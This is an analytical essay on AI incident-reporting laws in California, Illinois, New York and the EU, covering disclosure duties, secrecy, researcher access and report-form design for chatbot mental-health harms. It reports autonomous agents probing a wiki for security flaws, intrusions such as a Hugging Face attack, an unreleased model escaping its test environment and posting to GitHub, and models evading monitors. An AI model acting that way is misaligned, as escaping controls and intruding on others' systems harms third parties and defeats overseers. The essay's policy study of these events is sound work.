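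It is unclear how long OpenAI took to report the German wiki case. Four researchers found that 3,103 agents, identifying themselves as OpenAI systems, had made 14,666 edits to DseWiki, a site for software developers, between 11 May and 2 July. The agents used the site as a noticeboard, and some also probed it for security flaws. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had an incident report from OpenAI, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The report could have arrived as early as May or as late as 67 days after the last edit, when the press already had the story.

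| Incident | What the authority received | Time taken | Duty or voluntary disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Notification from OpenAI to the Commission | About one day from OpenAI's discovery | The Commission treats it as a duty; the testing exemption leaves room for dispute |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Briefing to the Commission before 30 July | Up to three months from the earliest test; time from discovery unknown | As above |
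| German wiki | Incident report from OpenAI to the Commission | Unknown; at most 67 days after the last edit | As above, with little measurable harm |
| RubyGems | No formal report, though the AI Office knew and was in contact with OpenAI | None filed | Disputed |
| Medicare portal | Unconfirmed | Interval before Australia was informed unconfirmed | No duty to tell Australia under SB 53 or the Code |

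Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, told reporters in November that the companies must always report an incident and that they had done so, according to ECO. Her answer supports treating the reports as legally required, but doesn't prove that they were. A company that fears a fine of 3% of its turnover has good reason to send a report even if its lawyers think the law doesn't require one, and it wouldn't tell the regulator that the report was voluntary.

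No report of any of these events under California's SB 53 has been publicly confirmed. OpenAI voluntarily made public statements and gave METR and Redwood Research access, and it chose the limits on their work. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to write its own standards for when and how to disclose such incidents. Company standards could be stricter than the law, but the company could change them at any time.

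California's suit against OpenAI alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. It didn't rely on SB 53's reporting duty. Attorney General Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The figure of 80 comes from the plaintiff and may mix trivial events with serious ones. Even so, if a tenth of them involved an intrusion into someone else's systems, reports of those eight events as they happened might have been useful to the emergency office.

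The Commission also had to ask companies for the information it needed for its overview. Stegmüller reports that it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission may not decide until January whether to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

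### Harms that the rules miss

None of the American rules tested here would capture individual psychiatric harm unless the person also mentions suicide or self-harm. Lowering the reporting threshold would not be enough to fix this. In the case Pierre and colleagues describe, only the hospital had both the diagnosis and the conversations. A rule that applies only to the company will miss most such patients, as the EU's rule probably does.

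Ordinary property loss is missing for a different reason. Everyone involved in the Replit case knew what had happened within hours, and the evidence was good, but the law did not cover that kind of loss. I think that is defensible for a single lost database, since Lemkin could complain, demand a refund or sue, and a state office would learn little from one more customer dispute. The exclusion is harder to defend if the same fault destroys data at hundreds of small firms, because each loss would be too small to report and nobody would count the total.

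Near misses are the most serious omission. The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted material on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused the model, and nobody is known to have been hurt. California had no right to a report unless the model's conduct met SB 53's test for deception. Under the EU's Code, developers are expected to provide data on a near miss only when it seems connected with a serious incident.

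The irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May is harder to judge, because outsiders don't know how alarming it looked at the time. If it included an escape from a test environment, a duty to report such escapes within 15 days could have gotten a short notice to Cal OES by early or mid-June. The office might have filed the notice and done nothing, or it might have asked OpenAI what the company had changed, about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.

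## Who can see the reports, and who can check them?

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request a state agency's documents. If OpenAI had notified California in June 2026 that a model had escaped a test environment, the public would have had no right to read the notice. SB 243's referral data will go online, but no outsider will have checked it.

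If an operator reports 11,335 referrals, as in the earlier worked example, a regulator or independent auditor would have to compare that number with the operator's own records to find out whether it is right. A researcher who wanted to know how many of the flagged users were really suicidal would also need a sample of their conversations.

### What each government publishes

SB 243 requires the Office of Suicide Prevention to post "data from the reports" on its website, in the words of a July 2026 analysis by the California Legislature. The law sets no deadline and doesn't make clear whether the Office must name each operator. If the Office posted only a statewide total, the public couldn't tell whether one company's count had fallen by three quarters. A public records request would probably reveal each company's count, because SB 243 has no secrecy rule of its own. It might also produce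 the operators' descriptions of their protocols.

Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of critical safety incidents "beginning January 1, 2027". SB 53 sets no later deadline, so the first summary could arrive that January or months later. Each summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last one. The law doesn't specify what that information must include, not even the number of incidents. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law doesn't require Cal OES to post the summary online, but the public records exemption covers only the individual reports, so anyone should be able to request a copy.

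Anonymity will be hard with so few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Even if there are now a dozen, a summary that mentioned an attack on a company hosting AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. Cal OES may have to remove so much detail that readers can't learn what went wrong.

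Cal OES and the Attorney General may also pass individual reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Other frontier developers aren't on that list, although they might benefit most from a warning about a fault their own models could share. The law restricts the quarterly summaries of internal risk even more tightly, allowing only staff with a "specific need to know" to read them.

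The Illinois General Assembly also exempted incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. The first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2029, two years after the reporting duty begins, and must include any changes to the law the emergency management agency recommends. In New York, Governor Hochul announced that the new office in the Department of Financial Services would issue annual reports. New York's general freedom of information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety, so individual incident reports will probably stay secret.

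In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information they obtain under the Act, including trade secrets. A journalist could request an incident report under the EU's separate rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Act has no counterpart to California's yearly summary. For example, outsiders still can't read OpenAI's report on the German wiki case.

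### Opening the logs and testing the detector

SB 243 gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no right to inspect an operator's logs or test its filter, and SB 53 doesn't expressly let Cal OES demand the records behind an incident report. California's Attorney General has a general power to subpoena documents in an investigation and could use it in either case, but would have difficulty knowing when to investigate, because nothing in a reported count shows whether it is accurate.

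Starting in 2029, California's Adam's Law will entitle auditors to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, though an operator may make them read it on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. This documentation surely includes the written crisis protocol and the results of filter tests, but it is less clear whether it includes children's conversations.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat the operator's tests, so an audit report could accurately describe a poor test without anyone running a better one. The audit also covers only compliance with Adam's Law, so the auditor has no duty to check the operator's SB 243 referral count.

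The operator, not the auditor, writes the summary that goes to the Attorney General. One of the operator's officers must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. It must cover the auditor's findings on safeguards, testing and material deviations from the law, so it should be more informative than the "high-level" version on the operator's website. Researchers may be able to get it through a public records request, because the confidentiality clause mentions the audit report but not the summary. The Attorney General could argue that the Legislature meant to protect both.

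AB 1405's rules on auditors should eventually make it harder for an operator to hire one biased in its favor. SB 813, California's 2026 law on independent evaluators, may increase the number of people qualified to test a chatbot. But Adam's Law, SB 243 and SB 53 don't require operators to give these evaluators access.

Illinois is more open about its audits, which start in 2028. A large frontier developer must give its auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything it has published. The developer must then post a redacted copy of the audit report online within 30 days. California requires only a high-level summary, within 90 days.

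The Illinois audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks, not the separate section that requires incident reports. The auditor would therefore check whether a developer followed its own procedure for identifying critical safety incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported each one to the state. If the state's emergency agency or Attorney General asks for the audit report, the developer may redact that copy too.

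European authorities have stronger powers. A national authority can request a high-risk system's automatically generated logs and the data used to test it. When the AI Office evaluates a general-purpose model, it can use the model through a programming interface, examine source code and appoint independent experts. It is unclear whether an evaluation of a "model" would extend to a separate program that flags suicidal messages, but the Office could still ask for that program's test results. It could probably also ask for relevant conversations, although EU data protection law would limit how many it could take and how it could use them.

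The table shows the access each law provides without a lawsuit or a separate investigation. For the frontier laws, the detector is whatever monitoring the developer uses to notice incidents.

| Law | What the public gets | Outside access to logs | Outside tests of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Data on a state website | None | None |
| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Counts on operators' websites | None | None |
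| Adam's Law | High-level audit summary | Unclear for auditors | Auditor describes the operator's own tests |
| California SB 53 | Anonymised yearly summary, on request | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Annual reports from the new office | Probably none | Probably none |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Redacted audit reports; anonymised summary by 2029 | Auditors, if reasonably necessary | Auditors, if reasonably necessary |
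| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Nothing routine | National authorities | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Nothing routine | AI Office, on request | AI Office can evaluate the model; a separate detector is unclear |

None of these laws gives independent researchers access to logs or detectors. California came close to letting them see audit results.

### The researcher clause in SB 1119

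Until summer 2026, SB 1119 would have required operators to send every audit report to the Attorney General. According to a June 2026 analysis by the California Legislature, the Attorney General could have shown full reports to a "qualified researcher" studying child safety, under a confidentiality agreement, and would have had to set up a process for giving researchers anonymised, aggregated audit data.

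The definition of a qualified researcher was loose because a person had to meet only one of three criteria: an affiliation with a research organisation (or relevant professional expertise), a legitimate research purpose, or a commitment to ethical and security standards. Read literally, the definition would have covered anyone employed by a nonprofit research group, whatever they planned to do with the data. The Attorney General could have corrected much of this through the confidentiality agreements.

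Both provisions were still in the 25 June version. The Assembly amended the bill on 17 and 28 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), and the enacted text contains neither provision. The official digest of the law by California Legislature staff doesn't mention researchers. Other ways for outsiders to see information disappeared as well.

| | Version of 25 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
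| Full audit reports | Every report goes to the Attorney General | Attorney General may obtain a report "for cause" |
| Researchers' access to full reports | Allowed under confidentiality agreements | None |
| Anonymised, aggregated audit data | Process for qualified researchers | None |
| Yearly public report on the audits | Required from 2028 | None |
| Incident reports that outsiders send to operators | Outsiders could read one another's reports | No right to read them |

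Under the final wording, an audit report that reaches the Attorney General is confidential "notwithstanding any other law", although the Attorney General may use it for enforcement. The law doesn't define "for cause". An operator has 30 business days to supply the report and may first make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, as long as it explains what it has withheld.

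The Legislature does not appear to have published a reason for removing the researcher clause. The simplest explanation is that the clause depended on a larger system that was also removed. In the June version, the Attorney General would have written the auditing rules and collected every report. Without those reports, the office would have had almost nothing to share.

Cost may explain why the larger system was dropped. In a May 2026 analysis, the California Legislature said the number of operators in the state was unknown and cited an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps worldwide. Annual audits of even half of them would have given the Attorney General about 50 long reports a year to read, summarise and anonymise. On 5 August, the Assembly's appropriations committee placed the bill on its suspense file, where it holds expensive bills, and released it on 13 August. The first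 of the two floor amendments came four days later. That timing is consistent with a concern about cost but doesn't prove that cost was the reason.

Industry pressure is another possible explanation. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill's compliance duties as too prescriptive and burdensome. The state would have done most of the work in the researcher process, but companies might still have disliked having academics read their audit reports. The only official explanation for the secrecy is a finding in the enacted law that it protects companies' proprietary information.

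Losing the clause matters, but it would have given researchers only limited access. They could have compared how different companies tested their crisis filters, and perhaps found that some had hardly tested them at all, but they wouldn't have seen any conversations or tried the filters themselves. In a letter quoted in the July analysis, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to go further and let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

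### Employees who know that a report is wrong

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected legal violations to a government agency. LawAI explains that this includes an employee with reasonable cause to believe that a frontier developer failed to report a critical safety incident. It should also include an engineer who knows that her company left half of its referrals out of its SB 243 report.

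She has less protection if she finds that the filter misses most suicidal users but the operator has correctly counted the notices it sent. In that case, there may be no violation to report. She could argue that such a filter breaches SB 243's requirement to use evidence-based methods, but that phrase is vague and her reading of it is untested.

SB 53 gives broader protection to frontier developers' employees who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI points out that this group could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. It doesn't include contractors or outside evaluators, whom AI companies often hire to test their models. This is a serious gap, because an outside tester may be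 the first to notice that a model is deceiving its monitors.

SB 53 protects these employees when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they go to a newspaper or a university. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the concerns with their directors every quarter. Whistleblowers' reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the Attorney General must produce an anonymised yearly summary of these reports, separate from Cal OES's summary.

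The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for failing to report an incident. A $10,000 penalty would hardly matter to a large developer, though an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages. LawAI also doubts that the authorities could do much with some whistleblowers' warnings. Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has obeyed the law.

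### Federal orders and lawsuits

Some authorities and courts can compel companies to disclose information regardless of what the reporting laws require. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children. Companies must answer such orders even if the agency doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The answers could include much of what SB 243 leaves out, such as how often a filter makes mistakes.

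The public may wait a long time for the results. The FTC can't publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information from the answers, and it normally combines the answers in a single report. It sent similar orders to social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. On the same schedule, a chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

Lawsuits can reveal far more about individual cases. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a bereaved family's lawyers can demand conversation logs, internal test results and staff emails. But courts often order the parties to keep sensitive material secret, and a settlement ends the process. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, so evidence that might have emerged at trial may never become public.

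Courts can order much larger disclosures. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned suicide, that sample would contain 2,000 of them. The publishers' lawyers may use the conversations only for their case, so suicide researchers cannot study them. But the case suggests that a company can extract and de-identify a sample this large when a court orders it.

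### Whether EU researchers can get data from ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental health. National regulators check that applicants are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025.

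ChatGPT doesn't fit this law well, because the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and conversations with a chatbot are normally private. ChatGPT's web search function is a better candidate, since OpenAI counted about 120 million monthly users of it in the EU in the six months to September 2025. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

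Without a designation, researchers can't use the Act to obtain ChatGPT data. If the Commission designated only the search function, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searched the web. That would exclude many of the conversations that matter most here, since a user can express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot without any web search taking place.

Most specialist companion apps are too small to qualify for designation by the Commission. Researchers may have more success with chatbots inside services it has already designated, such as Instagram.

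### Secrecy, and access under supervision

Privacy is the strongest reason not to make conversations public. Deleting a user's name doesn't make months of messages anonymous if they also mention her school, her brother's illness and the street where she works. People may stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they think strangers will read what they wrote during a crisis.

In SB 53, the California Legislature justified keeping incident reports secret by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is convincing while a flaw remains unfixed, because a report on how a model evaded its monitoring might help an attacker. But the exemption from public records requests has no end date, so it still applies two years after the developer has fixed the flaw, when the case for secrecy is much weaker.

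Companies may also write more candidly if they know that the public won't read their reports. The usual model is aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other workers, removes identifying details from their reports and publishes many of them. People who report promptly can avoid some penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies don't get that protection, and in Illinois and the EU their reports go straight to an authority that enforces the law. Secrecy in these systems protects a company's reputation more than its legal position, so it probably encourages less candour than it does in aviation.

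Secrecy can also let errors last for years. If a company has misunderstood its own figures, an agency that sees only those figures is unlikely to notice. Researchers could find such errors without publishing anyone's conversations. Statistical agencies have long let approved researchers study tax and health records in secure data rooms, where staff control what goes in and out. A researcher studying chatbot conversations would apply with a specific question and work on a de-identified sample that she couldn't download. Before she took her results away, staff would check that no table described only two or three people. A regulator should draw the sample, because a company could otherwise choose its best month.

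Even a small sample could show how often the filter's flags are correct. In the earlier example, about 12% of the 11,335 flagged users were true cases. Clinicians could estimate that share to within about three percentage points by reading the conversations of 400 flagged users chosen at random. The same method works badly for suicidal users the filter missed, because there would be only 150 of them among 988,665 unflagged users. Clinicians would have to read about 6,600 people's conversations, on average, to find one.

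Researchers could look for missed cases by running test messages written by clinicians through the filter and counting how many it flags. This would not expose any real user's conversations, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse it. An operator worried that the researchers would publish phrases that get past its filter could ask them to wait a few months while it fixed the problem.

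## What should a report contain, and what would that cost?

Even a researcher with access to a company's files can study only what the company recorded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four decisions that any system for reporting harmful events requires: which events to report, what each report should contain, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. The contents of the reports largely determine whether anyone can learn why a chatbot user came to harm.

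### Published designs

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed a common format for AI incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible fields from four sources, including a portal for product recalls. It kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

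Only seven of the 29 fields in the OECD's format are mandatory: a title, a description, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system was related to the incident. The OECD wanted a short form that anyone could complete. A bereaved mother, for example, may not know which model her daughter's app used. The format works less well for company reports, because companies can leave out the system's name and version, the date, and the number of people harmed. Governments that adopt the format can make more fields mandatory.

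*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a list of what mandatory reports should include. The list covers near misses, partly because these can reveal what prevented the harm. Companies would also submit technical documents on the model and its training data, which press reports rarely contain, and describe their safeguards so that investigators could see which ones had failed. Dixon and Frase also want an independent investigation agency, because much of this information is not apparent when a company first reports an incident.

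*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) makes the broadest comparison with other industries. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries and identified seven design choices, such as whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous, rather than a list of fields for a report. They warn that learning from mistakes and punishing them require different systems. People who expect a fine will not volunteer their errors to the agency that imposes it, so a government that wants to do both may need two channels.

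*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD, CSET and European Commission formats and drafts its own. Under this draft, a company would file initial, follow-up and final reports under one incident number and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. The initial report must include the model's name and version, the people affected, the type of harm and the suspected causes. Detailed technical information can come later, since few companies have it in the first week.

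The table compares these three forms with what a study of chatbot harm would need.

| Information | OECD | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Optional | Expected in technical documents | Required |
| Conversation excerpts | Possible as supporting material | No separate field | No separate field |
| Length and timing of use | No | No | No |
| Whether the chatbot had memory | No | No | No separate field |
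| What the crisis filter detected | No | Existing safeguards only | Safeguards, optional |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Total number of users | No | No | No |

The last row needs explaining because two of the designs have fields that look like denominators. The OECD's optional "breadth of deployment" ranges from a pilot project to widespread use across countries, so a companion app with 20,000 users in three countries could fall into the same category as ChatGPT. CSET's list includes "exposed population size", but Dixon and Frase define this as the number of people adversely affected, which is a numerator.

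In their separate monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues call on companies to record false alarms and missed cases, and to keep inputs, outputs and settings, but the reporting form has no fields for the filter's results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds a change log for each model version, which would show investigators whether the company had changed the model shortly before the harm.

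### Medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers file 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central reporting system. The FDA publishes many of the reports but withholds patients' identities, and under its rules a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm.

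These reports are useful for finding faults that recur in many places. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports about infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Reported faults included software errors and confusing displays. Some pumps read one keystroke as several, so a nurse who entered a rate of 10 might get 100. A single hospital might have blamed the nurse, but the FDA could see a pattern across hospitals, and in 2010 it began asking manufacturers for more evidence that new pumps were safe.

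The 56,000 reports do not show how often pumps fail, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, although hospitals had no legal duty to report then. Under-reporting is better measured for drugs. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Across that range, 1,000 reports could mean anywhere from about 5,600 to 50,000 reactions.

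A news story that raised the share of reactions doctors report from 6% to 12% would double the count by itself.

### Confidential aviation reports

Wei and Heim describe the aviation system that NASA runs as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it. NASA does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't use the reports for enforcement. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

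A crash in December 1974 shows why the aviation industry wanted incident reporting. A TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

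Collecting warnings is not enough, however. In November 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, American pilots used NASA's system to complain about the aircraft's behaviour and its inadequate manuals. The complaints drew wide attention only after a second crash in March 2019. (Some of them concerned the autopilot rather than the system implicated in the crashes.)

Governments keep excellent counts of flights, but analysts still can't calculate incident rates from the reports pilots send to NASA. Pilots choose whether to report, and those who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, which skews the mix of events. Analysts can estimate a rate for collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these reached the FAA's reporting systems, so an analyst can adjust the count for unreported collisions and divide by the number of flights.

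Researchers can use the overlap between independent sources to estimate how many cases all of them missed. Suppose chatbot companies report 60 suicides linked to long conversations, coroners independently identify 40, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The companies found 12 of the coroners' 40 cases, or 30%. If their 60 reports are also 30% of all cases, the total is about 200. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. Lawsuits would break that assumption, since a case that gets into the newspapers is likely to reach both lists, and the true total would then be higher than 200.

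NASA also runs a version of its aviation reporting system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave like airlines, because AI developers compete over technical secrets and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme. A sensible scheme would require reports of deaths and serious injuries, and give employees a confidential way to report near misses to an agency that can't fine anyone.

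### A completed form

In this invented case, the nineteen-year-old from the earlier examples survives, and her mother writes to the small firm that runs the companion app. The form below uses the labels "known" and "estimated" from Sidhu and colleagues and adds the fields their template lacks.

| Field | Entry | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | App release 4.2, running another company's June model; no changes in the previous month (known) | Does harm rise or fall after an update? |
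| System settings | Persona of a devoted friend; instruction never to end a conversation first; hotline notice at most once a month (known) | Did the app's design contribute? |
| Memory | On, with notes from 31 sessions, one of which records that she finds endless sleep comforting (known) | Do stored notes carry a harmful theme from one session to the next? |
| Length and timing of use | Seven months; about 2.5 hours a day in the last four weeks, mostly after 11 p.m. (known) | Does risk rise with hours of use or lost sleep? |
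| Age band | 18–24, by her own statement (estimated) | Which age groups are most at risk? |
| Relevant outputs | Replies to her six messages, with five exchanges before and after each. Two replies called endless sleep peaceful, one suggested phoning her sister, and none gave a hotline number (known) | Did the replies make her distress better or worse? |
| Detector result | Flagged two of the six messages; a clinician later judged that all six expressed suicidal thoughts (known) | What does the filter miss? |
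| Company response | One hotline notice; the software suppressed a second. After the complaint, staff saved the logs and removed the monthly limit (known) | Do notices reach users, and do later fixes work? |
| Outcome | Hospital admission for self-harm nine days after her last message; survived (known) | How often does serious harm follow such conversations? |
| Source of outcome | Her mother's email and a discharge letter; no contact with the hospital | How reliable is the outcome data? |
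| Confidence in causation | Possible | Which cases deserve a full investigation? |

The fixed window of five exchanges before and after each message stops the company from submitting only the chatbot's kindest reply. "Possible" is a rating from the scale that the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses for drug reactions. It means the timing fits but something else could also explain the event. Here the chatbot agreed with her wish shortly before she was hurt, but she had a history of depression and had failed an exam that week. A company employee should not make this judgement alone, so the form should also name the independent clinician who made it.

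The app firm can fill in most of these fields, but only the model's developer knows exactly what changed in its June model. The developer is also less likely to hear about the case. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. A reporting law should therefore require the app firm to forward serious cases to the developer, and the developer to complete its part of the form.

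### The denominators

A single incident report can't show whether heavy use is dangerous. To show that, the firm would have to file figures on all its users for the same period, whether or not anyone had come to harm.

| Quarterly figure | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Active users, by age band | 200,000, including 60,000 aged 18–24 | Rate per user and by age |
| Hours of use, and users by daily hours | 9 million hours; 8,000 people above two hours a day | Rate by amount of use |
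| Users with memory on | 150,000 | Comparison of memory settings |
| Users on each model version | 120,000 on the June model, 80,000 on the previous one | Comparison of versions |
| Filter test results | Sensitivity 85% on 500 labelled cases; specificity 99.5% on 10,000 others | Correction of the flagged total |
| People flagged and notices sent | 1,338 people; 2,600 notices | Repeated notices per person |
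| Known deaths and hospital admissions, by source | 12: seven from families, three from the press, two from users | Completeness of outcome data |

If six of the 12 people who died or went to hospital were among the 8,000 heaviest users, the rate in that group would be 75 per 100,000 for the quarter, 24 times the rate of about 3 per 100,000 among everyone else. Without the number of users in each group, an analyst would see only that the heaviest users accounted for half of the cases.

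A ratio this large would justify a proper study, but it does not prove that heavy use caused the harm. Lonely or ill people may use the app more because they are already in trouble, and a parent who finds thousands of messages is more likely to write to the company than one who finds ten. The firm could, for example, randomly assign consenting adults to a shorter daily limit and compare their wellbeing a few months later.

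### Reading private conversations

The most serious objection to a form like this is that someone must read what a distressed person wrote in private. This intrusion would be only partly new, because crisis laws already require software to scan these conversations, so fuller reporting would mostly add human readers. Staff could limit how much they read by completing the form for all known deaths and hospital admissions and a small random sample of flagged users, and leaving all other conversations to the software.

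Asking users for permission to read their messages would be more respectful, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Users who are ashamed of their messages will probably refuse, and they may be the ones researchers most need to understand. A health department could accept that bias in routine sampling and waive consent only after a death or serious injury. Relatives and friends who appear in the messages would still have no say.

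Like the messages, the form could identify the nineteen-year-old even without her name. The invented app has 60,000 users aged 18 to 24, or an average of 1,200 per US state. If a public report gave her state, her age band and the month of her admission, a classmate might recognise her. The public version should therefore cover the whole country and a full year, and the excerpts should stay in a secure data room. That protects her from strangers, but an employee or researcher who knows her may still recognise the story.

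### Outcomes that companies never learn

Companies would often leave "outcome" blank because they seldom learn that a user has died. Requiring them to ask families would be cruel and would miss most cases. Using health records would be better. Approved medical researchers in the US can already match the people in a study against the National Death Index, a national file of death records. A health agency could match a chatbot company's users in the same way and publish only totals, without telling the company who had died.

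A study of suicide risk would have to be large. If 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, it would need to follow about 235,000 heavy users and as many light users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. To detect a 20% increase, it would need about 4.3 million people in each group. Only the biggest services could supply that many. Hospital admissions for self-harm are much more common than suicides, so a study of admissions could be smaller.

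Matching also requires a name and a date of birth, and many apps hold only an email address. Requiring operators to collect identity documents for this research would create a new privacy problem. It would be better to start with paying subscribers and volunteers, and accept that they are not typical users. Linked records would not settle causation either. Researchers could compare users with similar medical histories, but they could seldom account for loneliness, because it rarely appears in medical records.

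### Volume and cost

Dixon and Frase would exclude mere hazards from mandatory reporting, because the number of reports could overwhelm the system. Near misses could also overwhelm it. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An agency that required a long form for every event would spend most of its time on the harmless ones.

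Sampling greatly reduces the cost of reporting. Suppose a trained reviewer needs an hour to complete each form, at a cost of $150. In the earlier example, forms for all 11,335 flagged users would cost about $1.7 million, while forms for a random sample of 400 would cost $60,000. That sample would be enough to estimate any percentage, such as the share of flagged users who received a harmful reply, to within about five percentage points.

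The sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the service. Filing a form for each of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week implied by OpenAI's estimate would cost about $225 million, but a sample of 400 forms would cost $60,000. The largest companies could therefore easily afford to comply if the law required only a sample.

Reporting would be harder for small operators, because building and testing a filter doesn't cost less when an app has fewer users. A hobbyist could easily complete one form a year, but could not afford a clinical test with 500 labelled cases. A public body could run one shared test for small apps. The law could also exempt the smallest operators from everything except reports of known deaths and serious injuries.

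Governments can add to the cost by asking for the same facts in different formats. Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates. AI companies already face several state and EU forms, so a shared format would save money even if it were longer than any existing form.

The benefits of reporting are harder to estimate than the costs. In one of the few measurements Wei and Heim cite, complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Fear of exposure may have made the companies more careful. It is unknown whether chatbot companies would respond the same way, and Wei and Heim did not attempt a full cost-benefit analysis of AI incident reporting.

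### Lawsuits

A company that writes "two replies called endless sleep peaceful" in its report gives the lawyer for the user's family strong material for a lawsuit. A rule like the one used by the FDA and the EU's Code of Practice would stop the lawyer from treating the report itself as an admission of fault. But the lawyer could still use it to learn which logs to demand.

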